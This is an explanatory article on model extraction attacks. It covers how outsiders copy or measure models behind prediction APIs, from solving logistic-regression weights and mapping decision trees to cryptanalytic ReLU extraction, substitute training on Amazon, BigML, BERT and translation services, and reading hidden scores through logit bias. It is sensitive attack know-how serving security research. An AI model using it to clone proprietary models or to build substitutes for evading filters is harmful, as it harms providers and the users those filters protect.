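# Model stealing through queries: copying code models and cloud prediction services, and inferring their hyperparameters and decoding settings

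## What can an outsider see of a model behind an API?

Model stealing, or model extraction, is the copying or measuring of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The developer keeps the model (the target model), its code and its training data on its own servers, and sells answers. Each answer carries a little information about the model, so a customer who collects enough answers to well-chosen inputs can sometimes build a working copy (the substitute model) or work out facts about the target that the developer never published. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Others have since applied the idea to large language models, including ones that write software.

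### What a prediction API returns

An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. A prediction API takes an input for a model and returns the model's output, usually for a fee. On the services that Tramèr and colleagues examined, a customer uploaded a data set, the provider trained a model on it, and the customer sent queries to that model. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge other people for queries, for at least $0.50 per 1,000 on Google. Four years later, De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, put the typical price of image classification at $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries. He added that some providers let clients download the model, but query-only access was much more popular.

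Language model providers mostly charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions a model from the company AI21 priced at $0.03 per 1,000 tokens plus $0.0003 per query. Prices like these and limits on how fast a customer may send requests determine the outsider's query budget.

The simplest target is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks a classifier's possible outputs by how much they reveal. A spam filter could return only the most likely label ("spam"), or that label with a confidence score ("spam, 0.97"). A classifier with many classes could return labels and scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all of them. The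 most revealing output is the logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores. More detailed outputs generally make attacks more effective, and in 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores.

An outsider can also see how long each answer takes, which was roughly 100 milliseconds per query for Amazon and 500 for BigML in the 2016 tests. In those tests, the delay only slowed the attack. Response time could in principle reveal something about a model's size, since larger models need more computation, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues deliberately left timing out of their analysis in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They cite a 2020 result by Wei and colleagues, who recovered the sizes of a model's hidden layers, but that attacker was on the same server as the model and so had much more than query-only access.

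### How a language model produces text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. First a neural network turns the sequence into a hidden vector, a list of numbers whose length is the hidden dimension. A final matrix then multiplies this vector and yields one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden vector is much the shorter of the two lists: Carlini and colleagues give 4,096 to 8,192 numbers for the LLaMA models, against a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. The last step is the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities:

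$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $l$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels in the fraction. Someone who sees only probabilities can therefore recover the logits up to a shared constant. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) work this out geometrically in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. APIs usually report the log probability, which is about −0.41 for the first token here.

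Probabilities are not yet text. A decoding rule has to pick a token, append it to the sequence and start the next round. Greedy search always takes the likeliest token. Beam search carries several candidate continuations forward and keeps the one with the highest overall probability. The other common rules draw at random, and three settings shape the draw:

- **Temperature** divides every logit before the softmax, so that values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens and values above 1 flatten the distribution.
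- **Top-k** keeps the *k* likeliest tokens and discards the rest.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Top-k with *k* = 2 drops the third token and rescales the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p with *p* = 0.9 has the same effect here because the first two tokens cover 0.91. In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) treat the model and the decoding rule as two black boxes in sequence. The model produces "inner" probabilities, and the decoding rule turns them into the "final" probabilities used to generate the text.

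How much of this chain a customer sees depends on the provider and, increasingly, on the model. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its text interfaces, a customer can request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, set temperature and top-p, and add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. The logit bias is meant for banning or forcing particular words, but an outsider can also use it to push an unlikely token into the visible list and read its score.

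The same page warns that support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before answering. In mid-2025 Microsoft listed temperature, top-p, log probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models. Support since then looks inconsistent. On OpenAI's user forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* contains an error message disallowing log probabilities for reasoning models, but also a user's report that GPT-5.1 still returned some. In another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user complains that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature value in a request without a reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 does not. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the raw intermediate working stays hidden on the company's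 hosted models. An attack that needs log probabilities may therefore work on one model and fail on its successor.

### What a code model does

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) defines a code language model as one whose input or output is source code. Its examples include the research models CodeBERT and CodeT5, Codex, which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and GPT-4. These models use the next-token loop described above for several tasks. Code synthesis produces a program from a description in plain English. Code translation turns a program in one language into an equivalent program in another, code summarisation turns a program into a sentence about what it does, and code completion continues a half-written file.

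Li and colleagues point out that a developer often needs only one of these skills. A much smaller model may be able to copy that one skill even if it could never do everything the target can.

Code models now also work as agents. Given a task, the model calls tools to read files or run tests, then uses the results to choose its next step. OpenAI's API returns each tool call as a function name with its arguments, so an outsider who supplies the tools sees the sequence of actions as well as the finished code.

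### Four things an outsider can take

**Parameters**, also known as weights, are the numbers a model learned in training. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of *d* inputs into a probability, Tramèr and colleagues could solve for all *d* + 1 parameters from *d* + 1 answers with confidence scores. The outsider must know or first find out the type of model, and must know how the service converts raw inputs into numbers.

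Queries cannot recover the exact weights of many neural networks, even in principle. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers on and sets negative ones to zero. In such a network, one can multiply the weights into a neuron by a positive constant and divide the weights out of it by the same constant without changing any output. Queries can therefore yield at most a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output on every input. Their method for computing such a model assumes a network with a single hidden layer and logits at 64-bit precision. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues extracted only the final matrix from commercial language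 models. They needed no prior knowledge of its values and assumed only that the model ends in such a matrix followed by a softmax.

**Behaviour** is what the model does, regardless of its parameters. An outsider can copy it by sending many inputs, storing the answers and training a substitute on the pairs. This requires inputs that resemble real use, and usually a pre-trained model to start from. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, gave their attacker 1.3 million public images for copying a classifier trained on a billion private ones. Some earlier attacks also relied on knowing the target's architecture or receiving probabilities with each answer. Li and colleagues' attack on code models required no knowledge of the target's internals or training data, and instead used a proxy data set of similar programming problems.

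**Hyperparameters** are settings that the developer chooses, rather than values learned during training. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* describes them as high-level details, such as the training method or whether a network contains convolutions (small filters that slide across an image).

*Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) describes an attack to infer the regularisation strength, a number that sets how heavily training penalises large weights to limit overfitting. The attacker must know the training data, the training algorithm and the learned parameters, but may steal the parameters first. This setting is plausible on a cloud platform where the customer uploads the data and the platform publishes the algorithm, keeping secret only its compute-intensive search for good settings. A language model's hidden dimension is also a hyperparameter,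 but an attacker can measure it from sufficiently detailed answers alone, without the training data.

**Decoding settings** are worth stealing only when someone else has fixed them. For example, a writing tool built on another company's model may hide a carefully tuned decoding rule. The attack by Naseh and colleagues compares the model's internal probabilities for the two most likely tokens with how often those tokens appear in the generated text. An outsider can get these probabilities from the API itself, from a reference model if the service runs a known base model unmodified or steers it only with prompts, or from a substitute model stolen beforehand.

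### Fidelity and task accuracy

A copy can be judged by its fidelity or its task accuracy. Fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the target, right or wrong, and task accuracy is how often its output is correct. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) sorts extraction attacks by the same two goals.

If a target model makes mistakes, no substitute can score perfectly on both fidelity and task accuracy. Suppose the target is right on 90 of 100 inputs. A substitute that repeats all its answers, including the ten errors, has 100% fidelity and 90% task accuracy. One that corrects the ten errors but otherwise gives the same answers has 100% task accuracy and 90% fidelity. A third that is also right on 90 inputs but errs on a different ten matches the target's task accuracy, yet agrees with it on only 80 inputs.

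Fidelity also depends on the inputs the tester picks. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement both on data like the training data and on points drawn evenly from the whole input space, since a copy may match well on ordinary inputs and badly elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" more strictly, to mean a match on every valid input. Fidelity is less well defined for generated code, because two programs can differ in every line and both work, and a target that samples its tokens may give different answers to the same prompt.

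### Why people copy models

The most obvious motive for stealing a model is money. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model with 340 million parameters that cost $61,000 in hardware per training run, and add that searching for a good design often costs more than the training. Collecting data adds to the expense. A competitor who copies the model avoids much of this expense and can sell a rival service, while a customer who copies it can stop paying for queries. Both care about accuracy on the task, so they would prefer a copy that corrects the target's errors.

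Other attackers want a copy on which to develop further attacks. Someone with a substitute for a spam filter can test messages against it until one gets through, without alerting the provider. Attackers can also use a substitute to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong, or to practise membership inference, where they try to infer whether a given record was in the training data. Fidelity matters more for these uses, because the substitute must fail on the same inputs as the target.

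Some motives for extracting information about a model are hard to object to. Finlayson and colleagues want customers to be able to check which model a service is running and whether the provider has changed it without notice. They think providers might choose to keep the information leak through log probabilities. Li and colleagues note that a company with a local substitute no longer has to send its private code to a third party.

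Most copying of a model's behaviour relies on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In its classic form, distillation uses whole probability vectors, but with today's language models it often uses text alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI lets customers store a model's outputs for use in its distillation product. Distillation becomes unauthorised when someone gathers the outputs against the provider's terms, though the training step can be identical. Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories of unauthorised distillation to obtain skills including coding and tool use.

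## When can a model's exact parameters be computed from its answers?

An outsider can compute a model's parameters when each answer gives an equation in which those parameters are the unknowns. For the simplest models, this takes school algebra and a few dozen queries. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016 against models running on commercial services. Cryptographers have since extended the method to neural networks, but so far only to small ones.

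### Logistic regression: one answer, one equation

A logistic regression computes its probability $p$ from a weighted sum of the inputs plus an intercept $b$. An attacker who sees $p$ can recover the sum by taking the log-odds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b$$

The right-hand side is linear in the unknowns, so *d* + 1 answers are enough to compute *d* weights and an intercept, provided that no equation follows from the others.

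Take a model with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5. Three queries settle it:

| Query | Score | Log-odds | Score to two decimals | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | 0.62 | 0.490 | $b$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | 0.92 | 2.442 | $w_1 + b$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | 0.38 | −0.490 | $w_2 + b$ |

Subtracting the first row from the other two gives weights of 2.00 and −1.00, to two decimals. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, the same subtraction gives about 1.95 and −0.98, with an intercept of 0.49. All three numbers are about 2% too small in magnitude, so the line that separates the two classes hardly moves. Rounding causes larger errors when the score is near 0 or 1. The input (4, 0) has a true score of 0.9998, which rounds to 1.00, and a score of 1.00 has no finite log-odds. An attacker can therefore recover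 the parameters more accurately by choosing inputs whose scores are not close to 0 or 1.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted a logistic regression for each of their two-class data sets, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices the attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries depends on the number of input features and not on the size of the training set, which makes it harder for a provider to recover the cost of training through query fees. An attacker could also use the stolen weights as a starting point for Wang and Gong's attack, which infers the regularisation strength.

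With more than two classes, each answer contains one score per class and so gives several equations. These are no longer linear, but an attacker can solve them numerically by adjusting guessed parameters until they produce the recorded scores. For multiclass regressions, one query per unknown parameter was always enough for a perfect match, and the largest model took 650 queries.

The same procedure is less reliable on a neural network, because the fitting can settle on parameters that fit well but aren't the target's. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs. Five times as many queries raised the agreement to 99.96%. Even agreement this high doesn't establish that the weights are the same.

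Rounding the scores did little to stop equation solving. Rounding to four or five decimals did not weaken the attack on multiclass regressions, and BigML already reported only five. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

### Decision trees: finding the paths

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether its size is above 40, until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Each leaf has a fixed label and confidence score. The score doesn't vary smoothly with the input, so there is no equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the combination of label and score to identify the leaf.

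Their example is a tree that sorts objects by size, from 0 to 100, and by colour. The attacker first sends a red object of size 50 and gets back the tag for leaf 2. Changing the size to 0 leads to leaf 1 and changing it to 100 leads to leaf 5, so the tree must test size on the way to leaf 2. A binary search between these values finds thresholds at 40 and 60. The attacker then keeps the size at 50, tries every colour, and finds that only red leads to leaf 2. The complete rule for leaf 2 is therefore that the object is red and larger than 40 but no larger than 60. The attacker repeats the process from every other leaf found along the way until none is left unexplored.

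The method can miss a test when the leaves on both sides have the same tag. A second version partly avoids this problem by leaving inputs blank. BigML accepted incomplete queries, stopped at the first test that needed a missing value, and listed the features involved. The attacker could start with an empty query, which stopped at the top of the tree, and then fill in one feature at a time.

On a public tree with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Another tree, trained on a survey about steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags. The first method's copy agreed with that tree on 92% of test inputs, and the second method's copy agreed on all of them.

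Rounding hurts this attack more, since it can give different leaves the same tag. Rounding scores to three or four decimals spoiled the extraction of most of the classification trees, although for two of them extraction failed only at two decimals. Rounding did not affect trees that predict a number, because the number itself identifies the leaf.

### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues then ran both attacks over the internet against models they had trained in their own accounts. Every copy in the table matched its target on 100% of the tested inputs.

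| Service and model | Data set | Queries | Time | Query fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Circles (synthetic) | 278 | 28 s | $0.03 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris (flowers) | 644 | 68 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits (handwriting) | 650 | 70 s | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | 149 s | $0.15 |
| BigML, decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 631 s | set by the model's owner |
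| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 s | set by the model's owner |

Amazon's models were harder to copy because the service transformed the inputs before applying the regression. By default, it sorted each numeric input into bins and learned a separate weight for each bin. The attackers found the edges of the bins by varying each input across its range and noting where the score jumped. They also had to guess details missing from Amazon's documentation, such as how the service handled blank inputs. They tested each guess by attempting an extraction and checking whether the copy matched the original.

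### When the service returns only labels

Without scores, the answers no longer give equations directly, but an attacker can still obtain them for a linear two-class model, as Lowd and Meek showed in 2005. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and searches between them for the point where the label changes. At that point $w \cdot x + b = 0$, which is an equation in the unknown parameters $w$ and $b$. Enough of these points determine the boundary, but not the overall scale of the weights, which doesn't affect the labels. In the 2016 tests, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores.

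An option that needs fewer queries is to train a model on the labels, query the target on the inputs where that model is least certain, and train again. The resulting model agreed with linear targets on more than 99% of inputs after 827 queries on average. Multiclass regressions took about 26,000 queries to exceed 99.9% agreement. For small neural networks, about 108,000 queries per model gave roughly 99% agreement on test data, and choosing the inputs carefully hardly helped. At that point the attacker is training a substitute rather than computing the target's parameters.

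### Why ReLU networks reveal their weights

The parameters of neural networks made of ReLU units can be recovered more exactly. Each ReLU neuron is either off, and outputs zero, or passes its input on unchanged. As the network's input moves along a straight line, its output therefore follows straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope at each kink comes from one neuron.

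Suppose one hidden neuron contributes $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ to the output. The expression in brackets is zero at (1, 1), so the output has a kink there. The attacker measures the output's slope on both sides of the kink and subtracts one from the other. All the other neurons contribute equally to both measurements, so they cancel out, leaving a difference of 3 × 2 = 6 in the direction of $x_1$ and 3 × (−1) = −3 in the direction of $x_2$. The neuron's weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 to −1, and the attacker can then work out the intercept because the neuron's input is zero at (1, 1).

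The common factor doesn't matter, because the next layer can absorb it, but the sign does. $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $3\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ differ only by the straight line $3z$, so they have the same kink. From the kink, the attacker can tell where the neuron switches but not on which side it is active.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, turned this into an attack on networks with several layers. The title comes from an analogy with ciphers, which also alternate secret linear steps with public non-linear ones. The attack proceeds as follows:

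1. Pick a random line through the input space and search along it for places where the slope changes.
2. At each kink, measure the change in slope in many directions and work out a candidate set of weights.
3. Keep the candidates that turn up repeatedly. A first-layer neuron gives the same weights at every one of its kinks, while kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent results.
4. Determine the sign for each neuron.
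5. Compute the first layer's output locally from now on, treat the rest as a smaller network, and start again.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker cannot set their inputs freely. At any point, about half the neurons in the previous layer are off, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights attached to them and has to combine partial results from several kinks of the same neuron. The attacker also has to work out the signs. If the layers get narrower, the attacker can often nudge a single neuron up and down and see which direction leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2²⁵⁶ combinations for 256 neurons.

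The attacker must also know the network's architecture, be able to submit any numbers as input, and see raw outputs computed with 64-bit precision. Under those conditions, the attack copied a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries.

### From raw outputs to labels alone

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced the exhaustive search for signs with a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Its main demonstration used an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the attacker had already recovered all the weights up to sign. In practice, the existing method for recovering them failed beyond the third layer.

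Liu and colleagues found two reasons for the failure. Kinks from deeper layers can be mistaken for those of the layer under attack, and the available kinks sometimes don't contain enough information to determine all of a neuron's weights. After fixing both problems, they ran the first complete polynomial-time attack, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered 99.9% of the weights that matter in one network, but only 73% of inputs were unaffected by the missing weights. The percentage of weights recovered overstates the attack's success because nearly all the weights in such a network are in the first layer, which is easy to recover. On a network twice as wide, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

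These attacks all assume that the attacker sees raw outputs. The 2020 paper noted that returning only the label would easily break its attack. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack that works from labels alone, but it took exponential time and its test networks had no more than four neurons, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. Their attack follows the boundary between two classes, much as Lowd and Meek did. The boundary is flat within one linear region of the network and bends where a neuron has switched on or off, so the attacker can use the bends in place of the kinks in the raw output. Carlini and colleagues reported extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons.

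*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) explains that when the 2024 paper's attack was run on trained networks, the step that finds the signs had access to the target's internals. A later version of the 2024 paper did this step without such access, but on an artificial network whose specially constructed weights make the signs easy to find. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Some neurons are active for almost every input, and finding inputs that make them inactive becomes exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposes recovering these neurons' weights from their effect on the next layer.

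Ito and colleagues combined these methods in September 2026 and extracted trained networks of several layers from labels alone. Their method determines signs without further queries. On the side where a neuron is active, its weights help set the direction of the class boundary. Over many bends, the boundary's direction therefore varies more along those weights on the active side than on the inactive side. Given accurate data from 50 bends per neuron, the method identified 506 of 510 signs in a network with layers of 128 neurons. The earlier method needed between 100 and 1,000 bends per neuron.

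The complete attack worked on narrower networks, with 16 neurons per layer. The table compares attacks that started from queries alone and recovered all or nearly all of the network.

| Attack | Visible output | Hidden layers | Queries | Match with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* | raw number | 1 layer of 128 | 3 million | error of at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
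| Liu and colleagues, digits | raw numbers | 8 layers of 8 | 300 million | relative error below 3 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, photographs | raw numbers | 8 layers of 8 | 930 million | relative error below 4 × 10⁻⁴ on 74% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | label | 4 layers of 16 | 5.3 billion | same label on 98.5% to 100% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | label | 6 layers of 16 | 106 billion | same label on 99.7% to 99.9% of inputs |

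Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise rather than real images, so their percentages don't directly show how well the copies would perform in ordinary use.

### How far this is from production models

The networks in the last two rows have about 14,000 parameters each, while commercial language models have billions. Query costs alone would rule out most attackers. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, which Google once set as its minimum, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $2.7 million and 106 billion about $53 million. The twentyfold increase between four and six layers is partly due to Ito and colleagues' choice to collect 400,000 bends for the deeper networks and 20,000 for the others. Each bend took about 265,000 queries in both cases. Deeper layers do need more bends, though, and collecting bends accounts for almost all the queries.

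Precision is the second obstacle. The attacks compare outputs for inputs that are very close together, and rounding can hide the difference. In the 2020 work, an error of one in a million in the first layer's weights grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could be enough to make the third unrecoverable, so the attackers needed a special procedure to refine each layer before moving on. Liu and colleagues name rounding errors as the main limit on their complete attack, even with 64-bit arithmetic. Many deployed models use 16 bits or fewer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) concludes that the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to its own 16-bit image networks, which are also larger and of a different design.

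Some weights may also be impossible to recover, however many queries the attacker sends. If one neuron is always off at the points where another switches, those points contain no information about the connection between them, although the connection may matter elsewhere. Recovery also depends on the type of neuron. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative number through. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network, they recovered between 51 and 57 Leaky ReLU neurons but no ReLU neurons, even with privileged access to the target's internals.

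Recent work is extending these attacks beyond plain, fully connected ReLU networks. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a ReLU variant whose slope for negative inputs is learned. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up one slow step of the label-only attack by several orders of magnitude, including on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose layout the attacker doesn't know, and cites work from the same year on units that are not piecewise linear.

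Language models present a further difficulty because their APIs accept tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, so an attacker cannot change the input by a millionth to look for a kink, where the slope changes. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used a different method, which doesn't rely on kinks, to extract the final matrix from commercial language models.

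## How is a substitute trained when the parameters cannot be computed?

When a target is too large for its parameters to be computed, an attacker can still train a substitute on its answers. The attacker doesn't need high-precision outputs or knowledge of the target's design, but the copy is only approximate. Most of the classic experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and targeted image classifiers, translation services and language models far smaller than today's.

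### The general procedure

An imitation attack repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and store the answers.
3. Train the substitute to give the same answers.
4. Test it on inputs held back from training.
5. Choose further inputs in the light of the result, and repeat until the query budget runs out or the score stops rising.

Many attackers go through the steps only once. Testing the substitute's fidelity is easy because the attacker can compare its answers with the target's. To measure task accuracy, the attacker also needs some inputs whose correct answers are known.

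The substitute doesn't need the same architecture as the target. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) found that two common image-network architectures could each copy the other with similar accuracy, and that larger substitutes did better. The substitutes started as networks already trained on public images, so the target's answers only had to teach them the new task.

### What the substitute learns from each answer

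Training adjusts the substitute's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the target's answers. Suppose the target gives each of $K$ classes a probability $y_k$ and the substitute gives it $q_k$. The usual loss for one input is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{probabilities}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log q_k$$

Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which subtracts a term that depends only on the target:

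$$D_{\text{KL}}(y \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \frac{y_k}{q_k} = L_{\text{probabilities}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log y_k$$

Training the substitute cannot change the last sum, so minimising either loss has the same effect. If the service returns only a label $c$, the cross-entropy shrinks to a single term:

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log q_c$$

Suppose the target gives a photograph probabilities of 0.70 for husky, 0.25 for wolf and 0.05 for cat, and the substitute gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The cross-entropy is 0.87 and the KL divergence is 0.12. Both are lowest when the substitute's probabilities match the target's. The label loss is 0.69, and it keeps falling until the substitute gives husky a probability of 1, so the substitute doesn't learn that the target gave wolf a probability of 0.25.

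The benefit of seeing probabilities as well as labels varies widely between experiments. In Orekondy and colleagues' experiment with 256 classes and photographs from an unrelated collection, substitutes trained on labels alone reached only 76% to 84% of their usual accuracy. Adding the two highest probabilities raised this to 91%, and adding the five highest raised it to 96%. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) found that using labels alone reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on tasks with two or three classes.

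How much probabilities help compared with labels depends on the attacker's inputs as well as the number of classes. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) found almost no difference between the two when the attacker had part of the target's own training data. Probabilities helped when the attacker had little of that data and used very different inputs. A plausible reason is that a label gives little information when an image belongs to none of the classes. A bird classifier has to label a truck as some kind of bird, but the probabilities it assigns to all the classes still carry information about the features it responds to.

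Translation services return text without probabilities. The substitute then treats each token $w_t$ of the target's translation as a label, given the source sentence $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log q(w_t \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

An attacker can use the same loss on any model that returns only text, including one that writes code.

### Growing a data set from a few examples

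An attacker with hardly any data can make more by altering what they have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the target to label them and trained a first substitute. They then made a new image from each old one:

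$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $F_c(x)$ is the substitute's score for the label $c$ that the target assigned, and $\lambda$ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Every pixel moves one step in whichever direction raises that score. The aim is to sample where the output is changing, so that the substitute learns the class boundaries with few queries. Training on random noise had not produced a useful substitute.

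Each round of new images doubled the data set. After six rounds and 6,400 images, the substitute's accuracy had risen from 19% to 67%, while the target's was about 95%. A second substitute, which started from 150 digits in a standard test set, reached 81%. Both were poor copies, but they were good enough for crafting adversarial examples, which was what Papernot and colleagues wanted them for. Images altered to fool the two substitutes also fooled MetaMind's model 79% and 84% of the time.

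*D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, says such copies have low accuracy because the attacker aims to approximate decision boundaries. An attacker who wants a rival product needs more varied inputs.

### Borrowing inputs from elsewhere

Orekondy and colleagues sent ordinary photographs to four specialised classifiers. One recognised 200 species of bird and was right on 76.5% of test images. They sent it 60,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a public collection that has classes for only about 1% of those species. The substitute trained on its answers was still right on 68.0% of test images. Across the four targets and two photograph collections, the substitutes reached 81% to 96% of the target's accuracy.

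They also copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, for $30 in query fees. The substitutes reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance. For this target they used only pictures of faces, since the service returned nothing for pictures without a face.

Even random sequences of words can work as queries. Krishna and colleagues used them to copy models built on BERT, a language model that Google had released to the public. Some tasks needed a little more structure. To copy a model that finds the answer to a question in a passage, they made each question by drawing words from the passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. They compared such queries with ones built on real Wikipedia text. In the table, the first figure for each copy is its score on the task and the second is its agreement with the target.

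| Task | Queries | Estimated fees | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
| Find the answer in a passage (word overlap) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
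| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not tried | 72.7% / 84.7% |

The yes-or-no result at 9,427 queries is weaker than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The attacker in these experiments also started from the same public BERT model as the target, so much of the copy's knowledge of English came from that model, and the queries were needed only to train it on the task.

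A model's answers to nonsense queries depend partly on chance. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The models' answers overlapped by about 90 points out of 100 on real questions held back from training, but by only 41 on random words. Queries on which the five models agreed made much better training material, especially in small data sets.

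In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the public translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent the services about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a substitute on the German translations from each. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. Bing scored 32.9 and its substitute scored 32.4, Google scored 32.0 and its substitute 31.5, and Systran scored 27.8 and its substitute 27.6. The substitutes also scored within 0.9 points of the originals on transcribed talks, a kind of text they had not been trained on.

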